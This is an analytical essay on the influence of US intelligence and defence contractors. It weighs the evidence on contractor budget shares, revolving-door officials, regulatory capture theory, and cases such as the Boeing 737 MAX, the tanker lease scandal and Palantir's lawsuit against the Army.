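Shorrock thinks this position tempts contractors to exaggerate. In 2010 he told Democracy Now! that a firm will not report that a danger has passed, because it wants to renew its contract. A staff paper for a 2011 Senate hearing, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Role of Intelligence Community Contractors Questioned* (2012), argued more mildly that the need for profit could lead a firm to slant its analysis towards future business, and that contract employees owe loyalty to their employer rather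 than to the government.

Government analysts, like contractors, gain when a danger seems large, because their agency's budget grows. Contractors may therefore only add to a bias that would exist without them. A firm that raises false alarms may lose its customer's trust. A good test would compare past assessments by contractors and by employees with what later happened. Only people inside the agencies could run it, because the assessments are secret.

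### Who can check

When the Pentagon tried to cancel the F-35's alternative engine, each engine maker had reason to publicise the other's faults, and Congress voted in public. Intelligence contracts seldom get such scrutiny. Shorrock reported in 2007 that nearly 90% of them were classified. Firms with cleared staff bid against each other for secret work, but a firm can't challenge a requirement it has never heard of, and a losing bidder can't take its complaint to a newspaper without revealing secrets.

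Most members of Congress know little more about intelligence budgets than reporters do. The two intelligence committees generally meet behind closed doors and put the spending details of their bills in secret annexes, such as the one to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*. In 2007 the House committee listed 26 items that individual members had added to the intelligence budget. It gave the sponsor and amount for each but not the firms that would get the money. Contractors know much more about these budgets and may lobby on them. One of the largest, SAIC, spent $1.33 million on lobbying in 2006, partly on the intelligence and defence budgets.

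Randy Cunningham, a California congressman, sat on both the House intelligence and appropriations committees. He took more than $2 million in bribes from contractors and helped one of them, MZM, win tens of millions of dollars of work for the CIA and a Pentagon counter-intelligence office, partly by adding items to secret bills. Neither committee caught the scheme, which a reporter for The San Diego Union-Tribune exposed in 2005 after finding that MZM's owner had bought Cunningham's house and resold it at a $700,000 loss. The case suggests that even a crude scheme can go unnoticed for years, but bribery on this scale is rare, so it is poor evidence of how often firms sway secret budgets lawfully.

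In July 2010, after two years of research, the Washington Post published "Top Secret America", an attempt by Dana Priest and William Arkin to map the complex from outside. They counted 1,931 companies and 1,271 government organisations working on counter-terrorism, homeland security and intelligence, and estimated that 265,000 of the 854,000 people with top-secret clearances were contractors. Their opening finding was that the system had become so big and complex that "no one really knows" whether it was keeping Americans safe (quoted in Common Dreams, 2010). This criticises the system's size and confusion more than its use of contractors, since a system staffed entirely by government employees might have grown just as unwieldy after 2001.

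The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, had begun planning its rebuttal before the series appeared, according to emptywheel's *The Intelligence Industrial Complex Prepares for War* (2010). The office then published a fact sheet stressing that contractors also supplied satellites, computers, rent and food.

Hiring private firms can make intelligence work easier to study. Shorrock told Democracy Now! that half the information in his book came from investor conferences, company filings and press releases. Listed companies have to tell shareholders where their money comes from, a requirement that doesn't apply to secret agencies.

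### Seventy per cent of what?

The claim that 70% of the US intelligence budget goes to contractors comes from a single slide. Terri Everett, ODNI's senior procurement official, showed it at an industry conference in Colorado in May 2007, and Shorrock published it in Salon on 1 June. ODNI replied that the slides illustrated trends in contract awards, not the size of the budget or the number of contract staff. Its spokesman told Shorrock that the figure covered everything the agencies buy, from pencils to buildings.

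An extract from *Spies for Hire* in *The Military-Industrial Complex and American Democracy* compares $42 billion of intelligence contracts in 2006 with an estimated $60 billion of intelligence spending, a share of 70%. The government later put total spending for fiscal year 2007 at $63.5 billion, which would make the share about 66%. The 70% figure is therefore roughly right as a share of spending, if the $42 billion covers the same agencies as the total. It is higher than the Pentagon's 54% partly because the Pentagon has more than a million troops to pay and the intelligence agencies buy very expensive satellites.

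Contractors' share of the staff was much smaller. Ronald Sanders, then ODNI's head of personnel, put it at 27% for fiscal year 2007, when the agencies had about 100,000 government employees and military personnel. If those 100,000 were the other 73%, there were about 37,000 core contract staff. A Senate committee estimated in 2007 that a contractor cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, against $126,500 for a government officer. Their total cost would then be

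37,000 × $250,000 ≈ $9.3 billion

or about 22% of the $42 billion. The rest went on satellites, computers, buildings and other services. The inputs may not all cover the same agencies, but even if the true cost of core staff were twice as high, most of the money would still have gone elsewhere. The 70% therefore mainly measures purchases much like those in the military-industrial complex. It is a poor guide to the contractors at agency desks, who make the intelligence version different.

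The share of contractors also varies widely between agencies. Lawyers for the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2007 that contractors made up 51% of the staff in its offices. The Nation put the share in the CIA's clandestine service at 50 to 60%.

Later articles have stretched the 70% figure further. In a 2013 New York Times article quoted by Daily Kos, Shorrock applied it to an estimated budget of $80 billion to put the industry's size at $56 billion. In *How Private Contractors Have Created a Shadow NSA* (The Nation, 2015), he calls the intelligence community "70 percent contracted", which most readers would take to mean that 70% of its staff are contractors.

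The newest official figures are two totals, one for the national programme, which includes the CIA and most of the NSA's work, and one for intelligence for military operations. The amounts below come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* and, for the 2027 military request, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

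| Fiscal year | National programme | Military programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

Neither programme's total shows how much contractors receive. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out disclosing any other secret budget figures. Applying a 70% contractor share to the 2026 total would give $76 billion, but this assumes that the share has not changed in two decades.

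Contractors made up 23% of intelligence staff in fiscal year 2010, the latest figure the Congressional Research Service could give in 2015. This appears to be a fall from 27%, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not confirm a similar trend. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) examined 287 contract records from eight civilian agencies and offices, including the CIA. For 37% of the records, the agencies could not document how they had calculated the number of staff. About a fifth of the records misstated the cost by more than 10%. One agency counted 16 full-time staff on a contract that another agency's method would have counted as 27.

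ODNI told Congress that the civilian intelligence agencies cut their core contract staff by about 30% between 2009 and 2011. A significant part of the reported cut came from new definitions and better record-keeping, and one office had stopped counting its computer help desk contractors. GAO's percentages do not apply to all the agencies' contracts, because officials withheld the most sensitive records. The audit also left out Pentagon agencies such as the NSA and the one that buys spy satellites.

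ODNI's personnel office told the auditors that it lacked the staff to check agencies' submissions more thoroughly. The office may now have fewer staff, since ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40%, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported further cuts in July 2026 that officials had not publicly explained.

### Why agencies hire them

Contractors can start work quickly and leave when a crisis ends, while government hiring is slow and the posts tend to be permanent. An intelligence agency may also have no staff with certain skills, such as a rare language or knowledge of a new kind of software. Rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) bar contractors from inherently governmental work, so in principle the agency makes every decision. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then ODNI's second-in-command, told senators in 2014 that there was no "right number"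 of contractors, according to Nextgov's *Does the intelligence community have a handle on its contractor workforce?* (2014).

The agencies' own data give the crisis argument little support. Only 5% of core contract staff in fiscal year 2007 were used to meet a surge in work, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were under way. Agencies cited unique expertise as the reason for using 56%. But of the 102 records in GAO's sample that gave this reason, 81 contained no evidence that the government lacked the skill. Although missing paperwork does not prove that the skill was common, ODNI gave the same reason for contracts to run workshops and prepare financial statements, which a government office can usually do itself.

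Congress is partly responsible for agencies' dependence on contractors, because it limits how many people each agency may employ. ODNI complained in 2006 that these limits pushed agencies towards contractors even where employees made more sense. Contractors then recruited officers whom the government had trained and cleared, and "leased" them back at a higher price. This gives the firms structural power, because an agency that dropped them would lose experienced people it was not allowed to replace. There is little sign that the firms asked for the limits.

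The assurance that agencies keep the decisions depends on how well they supervise their contractors. GAO found that, among the departments and agencies it examined, only the Departments of Homeland Security and State had policies that generally met the government's requirements for contract work that closely supports official decisions. The CIA and ODNI did not. Contract records were little help in identifying such work, because in at least 128 of the 287 records the listed function left out some of what the contractor did. In Iraq, the army obtained some of its interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison from the contractor CACI through an information technology contract.

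### Trailblazer and the system the NSA already had

By the late 1990s the NSA was struggling to cope with the growth of mobile phones and the internet. A small team of its own staff, including the mathematician William Binney, built a prototype called ThinThread to pick out the important messages from those the agency intercepted. Its developers put the cost at a few million dollars. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, instead chose Trailblazer, a much larger programme to be built by contractors. In 2002 SAIC won the main contract, worth $280 million. Trailblazer ran late and over budget, and the NSA abandoned it around 2006. Siobhan Gorman of The Baltimore Sun reported that it had cost more than $1 billion.

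According to The Nation, Hayden hired Sam Visner, an SAIC executive, in 2000 and put him in charge of Trailblazer, and Visner returned to SAIC in 2003. These moves are a good reason to suspect that SAIC had an advantage over other bidders, but they explain less well why the NSA turned down its own system, ThinThread. Hayden believed that industry had overtaken the agency technically, and he later wrote that ThinThread could not handle the volume of traffic. Without SAIC's connections at the NSA, he might well have given Trailblazer to a different firm, but he would probably still have bought it from industry.

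In September 2002 three of ThinThread's developers and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. His report, finished in 2004, criticised the NSA for using its resources inefficiently and warned that Trailblazer might cost much more than ThinThread and do less. The Pentagon first published the report in 2011, with most of the text blacked out. By then the FBI had searched the complainants' homes during an inquiry into leaks, and prosecutors had charged Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had helped the auditors, under the Espionage Act. They dropped the serious charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

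An auditor's report largely supported ThinThread's developers. But unlike the makers of the F-35's second engine, they had no company, no lobbyists and no factory in a congressional district, and they could not lawfully argue their case in detail in public. The inspector general did investigate despite the secrecy, but because of it, taxpayers did not learn his assessment of Trailblazer until about five years after the program ended.

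### Psychologists who judged their own methods

From 2002 the CIA held suspected members of al-Qaeda in secret prisons and interrogated some of them with methods that included waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation. Two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, devised the methods. Both had worked in an Air Force programme that trains personnel to withstand torture, and they adapted the techniques its instructors used on trainees. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its Democratic staff's study of the CIA programme. The study found that neither man had experience as an interrogator or specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda.

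Mitchell and Jessen also personally used the methods on prisoners. They assessed whether prisoners, including some they had interrogated, were psychologically fit to undergo more. After the first such interrogation, of a man known as Abu Zubaydah, they recommended it as a template for others. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA handed over nearly all of the programme's operations to it and other contractors. The company's contract could have been worth more than $180 million, and the CIA paid it $81 million before ending the contract in 2009.

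In its reply to the committee, the CIA argued that the two men's knowledge was so unusual that officials would have been negligent not to consult them. But if nobody at the agency had that knowledge, its officials were poorly placed to judge the men's advice. The CIA accepted that it should have done more to prevent a conflict of interest when the people who designed and used the methods also helped to evaluate them. It said that from early 2003 its rules barred anyone who used the methods on a prisoner from writing that prisoner's official psychological assessment.

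Republicans on the committee rejected much of the study, and its staff had relied on documents without interviewing the CIA officers involved. Mitchell and Jessen said that they had acted on the CIA's instructions. Officials made the main decisions. CIA lawyers were already considering how to defend coercive interrogation in November 2001, before either man proposed anything, and the Justice Department approved ten of the twelve methods that Mitchell suggested. The agency would probably have treated some prisoners harshly without them. But it seems unlikely that it would have chosen these particular methods, or kept using them on the same terms, without the two men's advice that they worked.

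Few legislators could object, because until September 2006 the CIA briefed only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the interrogation methods. The other members learned the details more than four years after the interrogations began.

### Mike McConnell

Mike McConnell directed the NSA from 1992 to 1996 and then ran the military intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and major intelligence contractor. While there he also chaired the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade body with serving officials on its board. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consulted the alliance's member firms on the office's strategy for the next decade, according to emptywheel's summary of *Spies for Hire*. In February 2007 President George W. Bush made McConnell Director of National Intelligence, overseeing all the US intelligence agencies.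 He returned to Booz Allen in 2009.

According to the same summary, McConnell buried a report on outsourcing as soon as he took office. ODNI did refuse to publish its first count of contractors in the spring of 2007, citing national security. But in August 2008, while McConnell was still director, Sanders gave reporters the main results by telephone, including the 27% figure. Contract spending had also levelled off before McConnell arrived, and the official staff share was lower in fiscal year 2009 than in 2007, though that count may not be reliable. These figures show no sign that he favoured contractors in general. He might still have favoured Booz Allen, but nobody outside the government can check, because its individual intelligence contracts are mostly secret.

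Comparing him with a director who had no industry ties would help, but there are few. James Clapper, who took the job in 2010, had also sat on contractors' boards or advised them, according to Shorrock. When the revolving door is this common, its influence is hardest to measure but may also be greatest, because officials who have all worked for contractors may never think of doing without them.

In February 2010, after returning to Booz Allen, McConnell wrote in The Washington Post that the United States was losing a cyber-war. Critics immediately pointed out that Booz Allen sold cyber-security services to the government. Within days, President Obama's cyber-security coordinator, Howard Schmidt, told Wired that there was no cyber-war.

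## How contractor influence differs from regulatory capture

Critics often say that contractors have "captured" the government. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it means that an agency has come to serve the firms it should control. Intelligence agencies pay Booz Allen to work for them, whereas a bank regulator exists to restrain banks. So although Mike McConnell's moves between Booz Allen and the top intelligence job resemble a banker's moves between a bank and its regulator, the two cases differ in what counts as evidence that a firm has too much influence and in which remedies could work.

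### Stigler and the demand for regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate firms to protect the public. In his account, firms demand regulation because it gives them the use of the state's power to compel people, and political parties supply it in return for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Each voter loses too little from this to resist it, as with spending on wasteful weapons.

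The favours he lists are cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. He thought firms usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. If ten firms split $100 million a year, each gets $10 million, but only $5 million if the money draws in ten more. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

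Stigler tested the theory on truck weights. By the early 1930s every state limited them, and railways had an interest in strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned one, where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly hauled goods over long distances, and where the roads were better. The data fitted all three expectations. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Stigler acknowledged that a similar test on occupational licensing gave much weaker results.

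Stigler's evidence gives modest support for a claim about regulation in general. A reassessment in ProMarket, written fifty years after his article, puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers attached it to his argument.

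### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people are too quick to diagnose capture. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what a man with a stake in the outcome predicted.

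Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated directing of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should provide:

1. an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong (they call such an account "defeasible");
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
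3. deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence that an industry gained from a rule, or had a motive to want it, is not enough to show regulatory capture. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule could equally explain why it survived. They think airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but they find the evidence of industry action incomplete even there.

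Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced the whole system. Stigler worried mainly about firms using regulation to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or their enforcement weakened, and they think most recent complaints about capture are of this kind.

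### Officials who think like the industry

The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how an industry might win officials over without offering them anything. He argues that officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Psychologists have found that even arbitrary groups have such effects. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random.

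Kwak applies this to American bank regulators before the 2007 financial crisis. In 2010, a large bank met with the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's existing regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, mistaking him for one of the visiting team.

Kwak concedes it is usually impossible to prove that such influences decided a policy. Officials who loosened the rules for banks had plausible reasons to think freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not show that the decision was bad when they made it. He therefore says that cultural capture is not always capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Carpenter and Moss make no exception for it, and would want evidence that firms set out to shape officials' thinking.

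### Whether a buyer can be captured

There is a good argument that contractor influence is simply capture. Firms use the same methods on the Pentagon as on a regulator, including donations, jobs for former officials and control of technical information. Stigler's list of the favours industries seek from the state starts with cash, and a contract awarded without competition protects its holder from rivals much as an airline licence once did. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would be just as clear with "procurement" in place of "regulation".

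Regulatory capture presupposes an agency whose task is to restrain the industry. If a safety regulator's decisions keep pleasing the firms it regulates, there is reason to suspect capture. The Pentagon is a buyer, and a buyer's decisions always please the firm that wins the contract, so the same pattern there is almost no evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for winners from a regulation is virtually certain to find some, and this applies even more to contracts because their purpose is to pay a supplier.

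The idea of strong capture also fits procurement badly. It compares a bad regulation with no regulation, which can be a realistic option, as when the US abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1980s. But few people think a country should respond to overpriced aircraft by having no air force. Critics might reasonably want a smaller one, though they would need to argue for that on security grounds.

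Officials' loyalties also differ. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment and so start out wary of industrial firms. People who join the armed forces usually want a strong military, which gives them common ground with arms makers. A programme manager also has to work closely with the contractor for years to get a working weapon. Kwak's three influences should therefore be at least as strong in the Pentagon as in a bank regulator, but they are weaker evidence that anything has gone wrong.

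| | Regulatory capture | Contractor influence |
|---|---|---|
| The state's role | Restrains the firm | Buys from the firm and needs it to succeed |
| What the firm wants | Looser rules, or rules that keep rivals out | More orders, better terms and fewer competing bids |
| What failure looks like | An unsafe product or a protected cartel | An overpriced or unneeded weapon, or an exaggerated threat |
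| Who can observe it | Customers, victims, rival firms and courts, often in public | Mostly officials, auditors and legislators, often in secret |
| How people judge the public interest | Against a statute or a measurable harm, such as accidents | Against an estimate of a threat, which experts dispute |
| Remedy | A more independent regulator, stricter enforcement or, in extreme cases, abolition | More suppliers, independent tests and cost checks, and government ownership of technical data |

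The table assumes that the state is the firm's customer. If the state instead runs the arms firms as branches of itself, as Melman believed, neither column describes the relationship well.

The Pentagon also employs people to restrain contractors, and contractors can capture them in the ordinary sense. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that managers at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks what firms charge, had changed auditors' conclusions without enough evidence, and that one office had agreed with a contractor in advance to limit the scope of an audit. That agreement is the kind of industry action Carpenter and Moss look for as evidence of capture. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to about half its size. Contractors may have welcomed the cut, but there is no public proof that they caused it, so it does not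 meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

### Judging the public interest by a threat

Regulators can often measure the harm they are meant to prevent. Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, so officials can estimate how many crashes a fault will cause and check the estimate against what happens. A defence ministry mostly prepares for wars that it hopes to prevent. If no war comes, its weapons may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have planned to attack. Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that can be proved wrong, but this is very hard to do when the account is based on a threat. Kwak notes that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, and decades of peace likewise do not prove that the spending was wise.

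To get round such disputes, Carpenter proposes in ProMarket that the public interest be read from the statutes Congress has passed. This works fairly well for an agency with a clear legal duty, such as keeping aircraft safe. It works badly for weapons, because the lawmakers who write defence statutes are themselves under suspicion. If Congress pays for an aircraft that the Pentagon did not request, the statute shows that Congress wanted it, but not whether buying it served the public interest.

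Stigler's discussion of oil import quotas offers a way to judge a security policy without estimating the threat. At the time, the US government justified the quotas by the need for a domestic supply in wartime. Stigler put their cost to consumers at $5 billion a year, twice the cash subsidy that would have satisfied the oil industry. He also argued that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, because the profits from restricting imports would have gone to the Treasury. If he was right, the quotas were a bad choice however likely a war was.

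The same comparison is possible whenever two options provide the same protection at different prices. It can show that the public paid too much, but not who was responsible. Stigler went further and inferred a policy's true purpose from its effects, which Carpenter and Moss reject as a standard of evidence. The comparison does not apply to most of the major arguments about defence, because the options protect a country in different ways. Choosing between radar aircraft and satellites, for example, requires a judgement about the enemy.

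### The 737 MAX

Boeing is both a regulated firm and a contractor. It needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify that its airliners are safe, and it sells aircraft to the Air Force. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do part of the certification work. These "authorized representatives" are paid by Boeing but have a duty to act for the FAA and the flying public.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

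The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In March 2016 its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that, about three hours earlier, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds.

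The committee blamed "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The public interest is easy to identify under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody disputes that airliners should be safe. There is also fair evidence that the FAA shifted away from that interest. When it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, knowing how MCAS worked, it required simulator training. But two crashes would have made any regulator stricter, so the 2020 requirement is an imperfect guide to what the FAA would have demanded in 2017 had it known how MCAS worked.

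The evidence of industry action is strong but contested. The minutes show that Boeing staff wanted to limit the FAA's scrutiny. Boeing told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the minutes suggest this applied only inside the company. Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes describing the system as new, and the committee found it "difficult to know" whether the company's omissions were intentionally deceptive. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

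Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it in the usual sense, because officials who lack the facts can make a bad decision while trying to serve the public. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "production pressures" and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors in the committee's report, and both describe Boeing better than the FAA. The decisions officials made when they had the facts are better evidence of capture. The committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It may have believed that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime,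 but it knew the risk, and accepting it suited Boeing.

Any capture was corrosive and probably weak. Boeing gained from looser scrutiny, but passengers were surely safer with the FAA than they would have been without it. Congress had also encouraged the agency to delegate more work to manufacturers, most recently in a law it passed weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress reversed course and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for the agency. A thoroughly captured agency would not have capped Boeing's production, as the FAA did in January 2024 after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA kept that limit of 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025.

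### The tanker lease

Boeing's deal to supply refuelling aircraft to the Air Force looks much more like a classic bribe. In December 2001 Congress passed a spending law that let the Air Force lease up to 100 Boeing 767s as tankers. Airlines had cut their orders after the September 11 attacks, and lawmakers wanted to keep Boeing's production line busy. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated the terms. In October 2002, while still working on the deal, she discussed a job with Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, and she joined the company the following January.

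Boeing dismissed Druyun and Sears in November 2003. Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced in October 2004 to nine months in prison. Sears later received four months. In a statement to the court, Druyun admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted favouring the company in other contracts, and said its hiring of her daughter and future son-in-law had influenced her.

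Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, applied to procurement instead of regulation, fits the price Druyun paid Boeing better than it fits the 737 MAX case. The public has an interest in paying no more than necessary for an aircraft, whatever the threat. By her own account, Druyun paid more than necessary, Boeing had given her relatives jobs, and she did it repeatedly. But she had asked Boeing to hire them, which makes this partly a case of rent extraction.

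Her confession explains the price of the lease better than it explains the decision to lease. Congress had authorised the lease ten months before she and Sears discussed a job, and James Roche, the Air Force's civilian head, strongly supported it. A different negotiator would probably have secured a lower price, and the Air Force would still have wanted to sign.

It was harder to tell whether the Air Force needed the aircraft so soon. Its officials said that corrosion was wearing out the old tankers, but a Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 2004 that there was no urgent need to replace them. Stigler's comparison for oil helps here. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that leasing the tankers would cost over $1 billion more than buying the same aircraft, and this difference did not depend on how many tankers a war might require. Air Force officials replied that a lease would deliver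 them sooner because it spread the payments. If earlier delivery mattered to the country's safety, the two options did not offer the same protection, and the choice between them again depended on the threat.

Senator John McCain led the opposition to the tanker lease, and Congress cancelled it in 2004. The prison sentences punished the corruption, but competition did more to lower the price. In 2011 Boeing beat the European maker of Airbus aircraft with a low bid for the KC-46 tanker, and then lost billions on it. Competition would not have fixed the problems with the 737 MAX, because rival manufacturers already existed and an airline in a hurry may prefer the aircraft that needs less pilot training.

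### Departments that license and buy

The two relationships also overlap within single programmes. The KC-46 derives from an airliner, so it needed FAA certification as well as Air Force approval. According to a 2019 Wall Street Journal report, it has its own version of MCAS, which compares readings from two sensors. Boeing designed that version for a different aircraft and different missions, so its use of two sensors does not show that the Air Force protected its pilots better than the FAA protected passengers.

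Contractor influence is hardest to tell apart from regulatory capture when one department has an interest in both the licence and the purchase. The State Department licenses American arms exports, but it consults the Pentagon, which also buys many of the same weapons. In the earlier pricing example, the firm had to charge at least $100 million per aircraft if it sold eight a year, but only $70 million if it sold 20. If the Pentagon buys eight and a foreign government orders another 12, the Pentagon can save $240 million a year. Its officials have a reason to support an export they might otherwise oppose. The manufacturer also gains, so the decision would look like capture even if no one from the firm had spoken to those officials.

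The Atomic Energy Commission combined the roles of customer and regulator more completely. From the late 1940s it paid General Electric to run its plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, and from the 1950s it licensed the power reactors that General Electric sold to electricity companies. The commission also had a duty to promote nuclear power, and critics said it could not do this and judge safety impartially. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear weapons plants eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which still hires contractors to run them and sets most of the nuclear safety rules they must follow.

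## Military systems that the contractor owns

The US government owned the plutonium works at Hanford and paid General Electric to run them. Contractors now own much military software and some satellite networks, which the armed forces pay to use. This ownership gives firms a newer form of structural power. An aircraft maker's power over the state mostly concerns aircraft it has yet to build, while a firm that runs a satellite network can affect an operation already under way by raising a price, changing a setting or cutting off a customer, without having to lobby anyone.

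A contractor that owns a military system can block an operation only if it refuses something the state wants to do, no other supplier can take over in time, and the state can't force it to comply. Critics often describe this power as a private veto over military action and say that such firms hold it. If the state has a substitute or can compel the firm, the firm may still influence the price or the timing.

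### What a state gives up by renting

An army that buys a lorry can keep driving it after the manufacturer closes. If it rents software, the supplier usually decides when to update the product and which features to withdraw. The licence sets who may use it and for what, and the supplier can suspend an account. The state may also be unable to inspect how the software works. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check how well suppliers' proprietary AI systems perform.

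Data formats can also tie an army to a supplier, though less obviously. If a supplier's program links a radar track, an intercepted call and a photograph to the same enemy unit, the army may own all three records, but the links may exist only in a format that the program can read. The army could change supplier when the contract ends, but it would have to rebuild the links.

A contract can reserve any of these rights for the state, and the Pentagon is a large enough customer to insist. It has the most bargaining power before it depends on the product. Vendor lock-in can build up without bad faith as units train on the software, other firms connect their products to it, and staff forget how they used to do the job.

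If moving to a rival costs S and the new contract would last T years, the present supplier can charge up to

S/T

a year more than the rival before it pays the state to leave. With a moving cost of $200 million and a five-year contract, that is $40 million a year. If twice as many units adopt the software and the moving cost doubles, it is $80 million. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, link to a report on a US Navy cloud system that could not leave Microsoft's Azure service without a rebuild. In wartime the months lost in moving may matter more than the money.

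### Palantir sues the Army

Palantir, a data-analysis company that Peter Thiel and others founded after the September 11 attacks, sued to make the US Army consider its software. The Army's main system for combining intelligence from many sources was the Distributed Common Ground System, or DCGS-A. By 2015 its data architecture was more than ten years old, and the Army wanted a single contractor to develop a new one over six years. Palantir replied that the Army could buy a finished platform, Gotham, which Palantir had been selling since 2009.

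A 1994 law requires agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and to check whether any would meet their needs before asking for bids. The facts in the Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) reflect poorly on the Army. A study it commissioned from the non-profit MITRE Corporation in 2014 recommended starting from commercial products. In July 2015 an Army analysis also favoured a mix of commercial software and new development. Another Army report that month concluded, without explanation, that significant parts of the work were not available commercially. In July 2016, a day after Palantir sued, the Army formally stated why it could not buy a commercial item.

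The trial court blocked the Army's request for bids, and the appeals court upheld the order in September 2018. Neither court told the Army to buy from Palantir. The Army then had Palantir and Raytheon compete with working software, and Palantir won in 2019.

The case is strong evidence of influence, because the court order stopped a purchase that the Army had already begun. But Palantir was enforcing a rule that Congress had written two decades earlier, and it won only a chance to compete. Lawyers disagreed over how far the ruling would change other purchases. Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018) suggested that the ruling might be one of the most significant procurement precedents of the decade. Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, asked whether it was "much ado about nothing", though he thought it appeared to give an old requirement new urgency.

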